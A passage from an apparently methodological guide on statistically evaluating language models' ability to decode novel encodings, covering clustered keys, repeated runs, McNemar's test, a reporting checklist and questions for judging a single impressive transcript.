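Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in the answers but not the differences between keys. With 40 keys and a correlation of 0.3, no number of repeats could bring the interval below about ±6.5 points. Counting the repeats as new items makes the interval much too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 scenarios 30 times per model. It calculates that treating the 6,750 runs as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 5.5. A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on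 new keys and repeat only a sample of items to check how stable the answers are.

The same issue affects comparisons between two models or two prompts. McNemar's test is a standard choice when both have answered the same items. It ignores items that both got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than you would expect from fair coin tosses.

Suppose two other models score 82% and 78% on the 1,000 strings. Only the first is right on 100 of them, and only the second is right on 60. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 comparisons if the models were equally good. But suppose the 100 strings come from just five keys, with 20 from each, and the 60 come from three. The first model then did better on five keys and worse on three, a split that could easily occur by chance (p = 0.73).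 Calculating from the differences between the models' scores on each of the 40 keys puts the gap at 4 points, give or take 11.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns of a similar error, in which testers count repeated runs of the same items as new items in such a test. Fang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their fixed and inconsistent codes. If many of their items shared one fixed key, the p-values would overstate how well the results carry over to other keys. That possibility is another reason to give little weight to the smallest gaps.

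Majmudar and Filatova deleted examples from linguistics puzzles and tested the effect at both the question level and the puzzle level. For Gemini, the p-value was 0.002 when they compared single questions and 0.005 when they compared puzzle scores. The deletion had no significant effect on the other two models, but their p-values were also lower at the question level. Puzzles that contribute several related questions would produce this pattern, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

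Using the same keys for both models is still a good idea, because a hard key lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other within each key cancels that effect. The tester then calculates the interval from these differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired results and groups of related items. To check the whole procedure, the tester can compare two runs of the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, in which any difference must be a false alarm.

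### A reporting checklist

A report on a novel encoding should give its readers:

- the exact claim and the score that would refute it, both fixed before testing
- the model version, its settings, any tools it could use and the full prompt
- the number of keys beside the number of items, how the program drew them, and which symbols the examples cover
- the exact-match score, with an interval calculated from the key scores, and the spread of those scores
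- the score in each control condition, beside the score expected from a model that uses only the evidence in the prompt
- separate results for stating the key, writing correct steps and following altered ones
- the grading rules, with counts of abstentions, unreadable replies and replies that ran out of space
- the number of runs per item, and every prompt the tester tried, including the ones that did badly
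- the keys, items and raw replies, unless the tester needs to keep them private for later tests

### Judging a single transcript

Often there is no report, only one impressive exchange that someone has posted. A reader can still ask:

1. How many attempts did it take? A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, and people tend to post the success.
2. Could the model have known the code already? Rot-13, Morse and letters written in another alphabet's order are all familiar to many models.
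3. How much of the message could someone guess from its topic, its length or the parts left in plain text?
4. Which symbols does the message use, and did the prompt already show them beside their meanings?
5. Does another rule fit the examples and give the same answer?
6. Did the model have a search engine or run code, and if so, what did its programs do?
7. Do the written steps contain an error that the answer somehow avoids?
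8. What does the same model do with a fresh random key and an unpredictable message? Anyone with access to the model can try this in a few minutes, and ten new keys with one message each will usually reveal more than rereading the transcript.
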